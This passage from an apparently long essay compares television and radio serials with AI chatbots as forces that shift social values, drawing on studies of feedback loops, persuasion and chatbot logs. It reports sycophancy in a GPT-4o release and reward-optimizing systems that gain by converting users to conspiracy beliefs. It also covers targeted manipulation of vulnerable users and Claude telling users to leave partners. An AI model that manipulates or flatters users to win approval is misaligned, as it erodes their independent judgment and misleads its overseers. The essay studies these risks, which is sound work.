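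| Source | Its trust in each person | Each person's trust in it | Product | Where beliefs settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | On the truth |
| AI | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | On the truth, with too much confidence |
| AI | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.44 | On something false |
| Broadcaster that barely learns | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05 | On the truth |

The broadcaster looks safe, even though its viewers trust it much more than the users trust the AI, because the table gives it only 100 viewers. With the same levels of trust, the product passes 1 at just over 2,000 viewers and reaches 20,000 at 40 million viewers, roughly the daily audience for novelas. Taken literally, the model implies that television locked Brazil into false beliefs long ago.

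This problem disappears if trust in each person falls as the audience grows. Qiu and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, where they say that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the source gives its whole audience a total weight of *c*, divided equally, each person gets *c* / (N − 1), the number of people cancels out, and the condition becomes *c* × λ₂ > 1. The condition then depends on how much weight the medium gives its audience as a whole and how much weight the audience gives the medium. A network that sticks to 95 percent of its outlines has a low *c*. A company that trains its chatbot to give the answers users prefer may have a much higher one, though nobody has measured it.

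The people in the model also never talk to one another or notice that the AI is repeating what they told it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, or anything the AI learns independently of people, could pull the group back toward the truth. Their proof shows that the group won't settle on the truth, but it doesn't show how far off the group will be.

The model's biggest limitation for our purposes is that it concerns a matter of fact. There is a true figure for the incomes of people from small families, but not for how many children a couple ought to want. A loop could still make everyone surer of one opinion about family size, and we might regret the lost variety, but we couldn't call that opinion false without taking a side.

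### Looking for the loop in practice

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with opinions instead of numbers. The language model GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with views taken from an online debating forum, as well as an authority they consulted. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert, but it only summed up what they had said. The group ended up near one extreme on each of four topics. When the topic was whether population decline is good for future generations, some of the simulated people went from warning that a shrinking workforce would damage innovation to saying that well-managed decline would be beneficial.

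This simulation shows that the mechanism can work on opinions expressed in ordinary language. It is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told each simulated person how far to trust the authority, and no new evidence came from outside. One model played every part, so its own tendencies may also have contributed to the agreement.

For evidence about real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages and picked out those about morality, politics or religion. They then measured how closely related these ideas were and looked for sudden bends in the trend on the days when a new version replaced an old one, since most other influences change gradually.

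On their main measure, the trend in diversity bent downward at all three replacements. Over the whole year, however, the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning to use chatbots for more purposes. On one secondary measure, diversity also seemed to rise after one replacement, though this could have been chance. When they followed the heaviest users individually, diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

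The researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred. To establish a loop, they would have to show that the new versions had absorbed users' opinions and were passing them back, which they can't do from the conversations. It is also unclear whether anyone's values changed. If everyone in a village comes to ask about dowry, their questions have become less varied, but they may be bitterly divided over the answer. A company could test for the loop directly by training two versions of a chatbot, only one of them on recent user feedback, and giving each to a random half of its customers. If the loop is real, the customers who get the version trained on feedback should become more alike.

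*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) makes a runaway loop look less likely by default. The researchers gave a model a trait, such as contempt for humanity or a superstitious faith in luck, and trained its successors on what it wrote. When each successor started afresh from the original model, the trait usually persisted or faded. In one set of 270 trials with documents, it grew stronger in only 12, and models whose traits grew this way tended to become incoherent. But when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own latest answers, the trait often became extreme.

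The danger therefore depends partly on how developers train their models. No people took part in these experiments, and the version with the runaway traits assumed that users would always prefer the newest answers. OpenAI's users liked the flattering version in the trial, but feedback and other signals led the company to withdraw it within days of its release.

People also seem to preserve some variety in groups that include AI. In a word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), 86 percent of the guesses were different words when people played without AI, 58 percent in mixed groups and 37 percent when only AI systems played. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews other experiments that suggest the same, including preliminary evidence that mixed networks end up less polarized. However, the mixed groups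 in the game still had less variety than people without AI, and variety in guesses is very different from variety in values.

Developers may also be able to weaken the loop by stopping models from counting the same evidence twice. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes training models to give less weight to reports that only repeat what an AI has already said. In simulated loops, this cut three measures of error by between 65 and 91 percent on average. Outside a simulation, such reports are hard to identify, because someone who repeats a chatbot's advice is unlikely to say where they got it.

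### When changing people pays

A loop can also change values because a system gets better results by changing its users than by serving them as they are. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can either show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But that turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points each time it shows him another. After three rounds it is 100 points ahead. If its developers train it to maximize Bob's satisfaction over three or more rounds, its best strategy is to convert him, even if none of them wanted that.

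Making a system less far-sighted does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets an immediate reaction but later loses the user's trust, and YouTube explored training for longer-term results partly to avoid it. OpenAI had a similar problem with flattery. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but by Carroll and colleagues' reasoning it could also favor changes that make users permanently easier to satisfy.

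They compare eight goals for such a system and find a flaw in each. If it serves the values Bob had at the start, it may keep him from improving them. For example, a therapy chatbot might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking because the patient approved of them when he signed up. If the system may influence Bob only in ways he would prefer to no influence, whichever values he held, it will often be unable to do anything. A mother-in-law who thinks a careless cook deserves a slap would probably object in advance to having her mind changed, so this rule would protect her opinion too.

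Long before AI, companies had an incentive to change what people wanted. Advertising agencies produced the early Brazilian radio serials for companies that sold soap and toothpaste, and Rêgo quotes a historian who describes how the advertising taught listeners that they needed a daily "beauty" shower. But these companies had to guess what would work, and they broadcast the same message to everyone. Automated training can try many answers and reinforce whatever works on a particular sort of user, without anyone recognizing the strategy.

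There are signs that this happens. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) points out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train for user feedback. In one of these cases, the chatbot's behavior also resembled behavior in the paper's experiments. These few cases can't show how common this is, and they concern harmful acts more than lasting changes in values.

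### When a measure replaces a value

Even a system that isn't trying to change people can narrow what they care about. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, which starts when people put a number or a simple description on something they value. They focus on what it captures and gradually stop noticing what it leaves out, so they have no way of discovering that it was a poor summary. A student who came to university to learn may end up caring about her grade average and become less curious without choosing to.

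Ammann expects AI to strengthen this process by pursuing the stated goal more thoroughly than people do. A recruiter reading applications may notice an unusual candidate and realize the firm has been looking for the wrong sort of person. Software that applies the firm's criteria will reject the candidate, and the firm won't learn that its criteria were wrong. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies to suit a man's existing tastes may never suggest one that would have given him a new taste.

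User feedback is a crude measure of what people value. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants, through practical goals and a sense of identity, to a person's most general values. A thumbs-up is mostly evidence of momentary wants. A woman may give one to a chatbot that takes her side in a quarrel with her husband, even if she would rather be the kind of person who listens to him.

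Television ratings were crude too, since they counted viewers without measuring what the viewers thought. But Globo's writers also listened to people. Manoel Carlos talked to his family, his doorman and the people at his bookshop, and took notice when five or six of them said the same thing. In OpenAI's case, a few testers had similar misgivings, but the company trusted the numbers. It has since said that it will hold back a release because of such impressions even when the numbers look good. Value collapse is therefore a risk for any medium that relies on measurements. AI developers have many more measurements, which makes it easier for them to ignore what a few people tell them.

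### One pooled audience or many private ones

Qiu and colleagues point out that the chatbots of 2025 mostly learned from all their users together, whereas a social media feed adapts to each user. In this respect, those chatbots differed from the common picture of AI as an extreme version of the personalized feed. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* quotes an argument that groups chatbots with radio and television instead of social media. According to that argument, social media let almost anyone publish and so spread radical views, while broadcasting was expensive to enter and favored elites and experts.

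If that is right, the history of broadcasting is a better guide to chatbots than the recent history of feeds, which helps the parity argument. The danger would be that everyone comes to think alike, rather than that society splits into hostile camps. But chatbots do not exactly resemble broadcasting. In discussing language, *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) notes that mass media usually draw on many writers and speakers, while a single model can produce a different text for each of its millions of users.

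Chatbots that remember their users are becoming more like feeds. Qiu and colleagues think this would only replace one big echo chamber with many small ones. In their formula, however, one person and her assistant make N equal to 2, so lock-in from double counting requires the product of the two trust values alone to exceed 1. At least one of them would have to trust the other more than itself. If trust stays the same, this kind of lock-in should therefore be less likely between one user and her assistant than in a large group.

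Personal assistants could cause a different kind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose values adapt to changing circumstances while her assistant pulls her back toward the values she used to have. The assistant doesn't mean to hold her back. It works from a picture of her that it has built up over time, and that picture is always somewhat out of date. If circumstances change at a steady rate, she lags behind them by this many steps:

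(α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she learns from experience. With the researchers' usual settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if she had no assistant. With four times the pull, she would be 100 steps behind. With the original pull and an assistant that updated five times as fast, she would be 24 steps behind. She has little reason to stop using the assistant, since the two agree even when both are out of date.

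These figures come from equations, not from observing people. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that at any time some set of values fits the circumstances best and that people gain by adopting it, but they don't claim that those values are morally right. If a society were becoming crueler, an assistant that kept its user's values from changing would benefit her and her neighbors.

Training an AI on pooled data from its users might push everyone toward the same values, while giving it a memory of each user might keep people at the values they already have. A company can do both, and which effect would be stronger is hard to predict. Television posed little risk of the second effect, because a network that showed everyone the same program could not preserve each viewer's old opinions.

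### Whether a tighter loop needs a new standard

Speed alone does not make AI's loop different in kind, since novela writers sometimes responded to their audience faster than OpenAI retrained its model. The stronger argument is that AI's loop is tighter. In Qiu and colleagues' model, raising both trust values from 0.1 to 0.12 turns a group that finds the truth into one that never will, so a modest difference in degree can have a drastic effect.

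But we wouldn't need a new standard to see what was wrong. A false belief that nobody could correct would count against the chatbots by the outcome standard if it led people to live worse lives. It would also count against them by the process standard, because users would have mistaken an echo of their own opinions for independent advice. We could judge a television network the same way by either standard if it deferred to its audience closely enough and its audience trusted it enough. On present evidence, the loop between AI and its users differs from television in degree, and it is a good reason for more caution.

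We should also be cautious about treating users' agreement as a sign of success. Normally, when millions of people with different experiences come to agree about something, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. But once a loop has passed the threshold, their agreement mostly reflects what the first users happened to think. A company in that position could ask ten million customers whether its chatbot gives good advice about marriage and learn hardly more than it would have by asking the first few hundred.

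## Whether a society can still see, dispute and reverse the change

If customers' approval can't show that a chatbot is giving bad advice, something else has to. Ammann's test is demanding because each person must be able to slow, stop or redirect the change in her own values. A society can protect itself without every member having that ability. Nobody can smell carbon monoxide, and a tenant can't learn from a notice on a boiler whether it is leaking, but a town can protect people with detectors and inspections. Similarly, a woman who can't tell what television serials are doing to her opinions may live in a country that can find out, argue about it and change what the stations show.

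A society keeps control in this sense only if enough people can learn that values are shifting and why, argue about it in public, and change the medium or give it up. People in the Indian cable villages could easily discuss the serials, because their neighbors watched the same ones, and they could put the cable entrepreneur out of business by canceling their subscriptions. But probably few of them knew that attitudes to wife-beating were changing, which economists discovered from a survey about aging.

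### Hearing it together

In 2013 a researcher working with UNESCO tested whether a soap opera affects people differently when they know others are listening. The experiment took place in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. The hour-long program was about a loving husband who gradually turns violent. Its script included the claim that citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong. A loudspeaker on the town hall broadcast the program to part of the village, while hills blocked the sound from the rest. Some randomly chosen households within earshot were also invited to listen together in a cafeteria. Interviewers privately gave some households out of earshot the program on a CD and hinted that nobody else had it.

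Interviewers questioned 340 people over the next few days. The CD had no detectable effect. Compared with people who got the CD, those invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group for abused women, and 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbor beat his wife. Only about a quarter of invited households went to the cafeteria, but many of the others apparently listened at home, and they had learned from the invitation that the village would be listening. People who had only the loudspeaker changed less consistently. Who could hear it depended on the terrain, so the two parts of the village may have differed in other ways, although their households had similar recorded characteristics.

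The likely explanation is common knowledge, which means that everyone in a group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose five sisters-in-law all privately think beating is wrong, but each will say so only if she expects at least two of the others to support her. If each hears the story alone on a CD, she has no new reason to expect support, so all five stay silent. If they hear it from a loudspeaker, each knows that the other four heard it and know that she did too. All five may now speak up, though none has changed her opinion.

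Cable television was public too, so some of the Indian women may have changed their answers because they had a new idea of what their neighbors would accept.

Publicity makes a broadcast easier to dispute, but also more powerful. People who believe a claim about what their neighbors think may act on it, even if it is false. The writers in Mexico used this effect to protect wives, but it could also help Rwandan hate radio make killing seem normal.

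*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) describes an experiment with *New Dawn*, a Rwandan radio serial whose makers hoped to reconcile people after the genocide. In the story, a boy and a girl from two hostile communities fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Every month for a year, research assistants played four episodes to groups of 40 adults in six communities. Groups in six similar communities heard a serial about health instead.

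Paluck concluded that *New Dawn* changed listeners' behavior and their idea of social norms, but did little to change their personal beliefs. If someone would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, hearing the serial lowered it to about 40 percent. Listeners also became more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree. But they were no more likely than the health listeners to accept what the serial taught about the causes of violence.

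The distinction between "beliefs" and "norms" doesn't match the one between facts and values. Most of the "beliefs" were factual, such as whether mass violence comes suddenly. Some of the "norms" concerned what listeners would tell their own children or thought people should do, which is closer to a value. So *New Dawn* may have changed some values after all. But it didn't change the one plainly moral belief, that people who stand by while others do evil share the responsibility.

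At the end of the year, Paluck's team gave each group a stereo and recorded how its members decided to share it. In the health groups, someone usually proposed handing it to the local authority, and the rest agreed. Across all six communities, the health listeners raised one dissenting opinion and the *New Dawn* listeners raised seven. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a broadcast can make a community better at disputing things, perhaps including later broadcasts. In Burkina Faso, by contrast, public debate on the radio seems to have pressured women to conform.

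A chatbot is more like the CD, because a woman who asks it about her husband doesn't know what it has told her neighbor. The persuasion experiments show that private conversations can change opinions. In the imagined chatbot region, acceptance of wife-beating could therefore fall by ten points while each woman thought her neighbors still accepted it. Nobody would dispute the change, because nobody would know it had happened. That could change quickly if people learned that they were all getting the same answer from the same chatbot.

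### What users notice

Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether a chatbot has influenced them. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate chatbots on seven measures, including trustworthiness and intelligence, and the scores did not predict whose priorities had shifted. Teng and colleagues reported equal ratings for their persuading and neutral chatbots, but these covered only how likable and convincing each chatbot was. They don't quite prove that participants missed the persuasion, because people can like someone who is obviously trying to persuade them.

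Warnings don't seem to help much. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about questions such as the death penalty with an AI assistant that suggested ways to complete their sentences. The suggestions favored one side, and the writers' attitudes moved toward that side more than those of people who saw similar suggestions as fixed text. According to Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, even people who used none of the suggested words were affected. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

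The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterward. Neither message reduced the shift, although both drew on the wording of notices in real AI products. The experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they don't show a lasting change in values, but they suggest that warnings alone won't protect users. A writer can't learn from a warning about an assistant's bias which of her opinions the assistant has affected. A society could still test the assistant and require the company to fix it.

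AI's influence can also reach people who never use a chatbot. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, the advice participants wrote shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with messages the same model had sent another participant about the same dilemma. The difference was only five to seven percent of the advice's vocabulary, but there were similar traces in its meaning. Anyone who received such advice from a friend would naturally assume it was the friend's own.

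### Three chatbots, one direction

Readers who distrust one newspaper can buy another, but competition between AI companies may not offer similar protection. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, which provides a rough test, participants used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the average change in values was in a similar direction for all three groups. The study measured direction on a circle of values devised by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, where 315 degrees represents a greater concern with one's own interests. The average changes were at 300, 298 and 290 degrees. People who read a fixed text changed about a third as much, and in a different direction.

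When everyone's values shift in the same direction, the change is hard to see from inside the society, just as comparing clocks won't reveal that every clock in town has lost five minutes. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' rankings of their values had become more alike, but that doesn't rule out a common shift, because people who start from different places and move the same distance in the same direction stay as far apart as before. A society could therefore keep all its visible disagreements while everyone's priorities moved.

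This evidence is suggestive at best. The three chatbots had the same instructions and discussed the same dilemmas, each of which set personal interests against duties to others. The study included no human partners, so discussing the dilemmas with a person might have had the same effect. The direction of each group's shift was uncertain by about 20 degrees either way, and the shift had faded by the next task. Even so, anyone who expects competition to preserve a variety of influences needs to show that the competing products influence people differently. Paluck makes a similar point about richer countries, where hundreds of media outlets may offer much the same thing. Under Globo's near-monopoly in Brazil, viewers who disliked what novelas were teaching at least knew who was responsible.

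### What the company's records show

A company that runs a chatbot can keep both sides of every conversation, whereas a television set kept no record of what a village family said about a show's heroine. Sharma and colleagues searched such chatbot records for people who had let Claude make their moral judgments for them. They call this "value judgment distortion potential" because the AI's values could override the user's, whether or not they do.

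They graded each conversation as having no such potential, or mild, moderate or severe potential. A user who occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a question of values counts as mild. One who regularly relies on it to decide what is right, or asks whether she is a good person, counts as moderate. One who systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI, for example by saying that she trusts only its ethical guidance, counts as severe.

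AI models graded the conversations and summarized common patterns, so the researchers could study them without reading everyone's messages. In one week of December 2025, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe. Even at the lower rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have 10,000 severe ones.

In one pattern among the severe cases, users asked whether they were wrong in a romantic relationship or whether their partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "abusive" and told some users that they had to leave, without helping them work out what they valued. Across the moderate and severe cases, users rarely argued back. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment.

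Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgment had actually become distorted, but they warn that this does not mean there were none. They could detect distortion only if the user showed that they recognized it in the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. Someone who had fully adopted the chatbot's values would have nothing to regret, so the method is least likely to detect distortion in these users.

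The grades are also rough. In more than 95 percent of test cases, the AI's grade was within one level of a human's. But there are only four levels, so a grader who called every conversation mild would still be within one level on all but the severe ones.

The grades measure how often people leave a moral judgment to Claude, but they don't record what Claude tells them. That is a bigger gap for a society trying to notice a change in its values, because the grades could stay the same while Claude's advice on marriage shifted from patience to divorce. To detect that shift, researchers would have to compare Claude's answers over time and survey the people who received them.

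### Whether AI is easier to inspect

Defenders of AI can fairly reply that this is more than anyone knew about village television while it was changing people's attitudes. An inspector with access to the records could find out what a chatbot had said about wife-beating in every district. Outsiders could ask it the same question a thousand times, varying the husband's excuse. In Rahman and colleagues' study, each chatbot's replies to different people about the same dilemma were much more alike than those people's messages were. Repeated questions should therefore give outsiders a fair idea of what other users hear, at least if the chatbot doesn't remember its users.

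Outsiders could study television without asking the network for its records. La Ferrara and colleagues could count the children of heroines in novelas from decades earlier because the programs had been public. Outsiders can see what a chatbot tells them, but not what other people have asked it or how those people responded. Publishing those conversations would destroy the privacy that makes people willing to ask about their marriages. Sharma and colleagues' summaries offer a way around this, but the lead researchers worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For society to see what the company sees, independent researchers would need to be able to run the same kind of analysis.

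Some AI companies also publish specifications that describe how their models should behave. Critics can dispute these, whereas no viewer could look up a network's policy on the size of fictional families. However, a model can follow harmless instructions and still shift people's priorities, at least for a while, as Rahman and colleagues' chatbots did. An auditor who read only those instructions would have found nothing wrong, so a useful audit would have to measure people's priorities before and after they use the system.

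A user can also ask a chatbot to argue the opposite case, which viewers could not ask of a soap opera. This helps someone who suspects a bias, but most people in the writing experiments did not suspect one. The Transmitter reports that people often describe flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair" even when the chatbots only echo the user's own views. Companies could program chatbots to offer the opposing case without being asked, which would help more people, although the same system would be choosing the arguments on both sides.

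### Turning back

A rule can put the opposing case before people who haven't asked for it, as one did with cigarette advertising in the United States. From 1967, stations that ran cigarette commercials also had to broadcast messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per person fell over the next few years. Congress banned the commercials from 1971. Most of the free messages then disappeared too, and consumption rose again for a time. Other things affected smoking in those years, but the messages may have reduced it more than the ban did. A similar rule could require a chatbot that gives moral advice to include the strongest objection to that advice.

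Other attempts to reverse television's influence were less admirable. In 2008 Afghanistan's government ordered stations to stop showing several Indian soap operas after clerics complained about them. One was the serial about mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law that had been so popular in India, and its station at first refused to stop showing it. Khomeini's suspension of *Oshin* was a similar case. A government's power to block a medium does not necessarily give society control over it. If husbands and clerics make the decision, wives may lose what they gained from the new attitudes.

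Opposition can also begin at home. In the Mexican experiment, people invited to the cafeteria became more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. They may have realized how common violence was, or they may have expected some men to react violently when more women spoke out.

Even a government that fully controls the media may be unable to bring old values back. Despite China's payments to parents, births there remain far below the level needed to keep the population steady. Housing, work and the cost of education also affect how many children people have, so the low birth rate does not prove that a preference for small families is permanent. But it suggests that a society should try to notice a value change early, while changing the medium can still affect it.

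Companies can change AI faster than anyone could change television. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o worldwide within days of releasing it. But people noticed the flattery because it was extreme, and they might not notice a gradual change in the advice AI gives about marriage. Users may also resist a change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people protested that it soon restored the old one for paying customers. Companies also cannot take back a model that people have downloaded to their own computers.

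Nobody has yet shown that AI has changed the values of a whole population, and no country is known to have reversed such a change. Companies could make a change easier to notice by keeping old versions of their models. Every year, independent researchers could ask the old and new versions the same questions about marriage, children and obedience, and publish the answers alongside surveys of what people think. If the answers and public opinion moved in the same direction, people would have a reason to investigate and debate whether AI was responsible, though this would not prove that it was.
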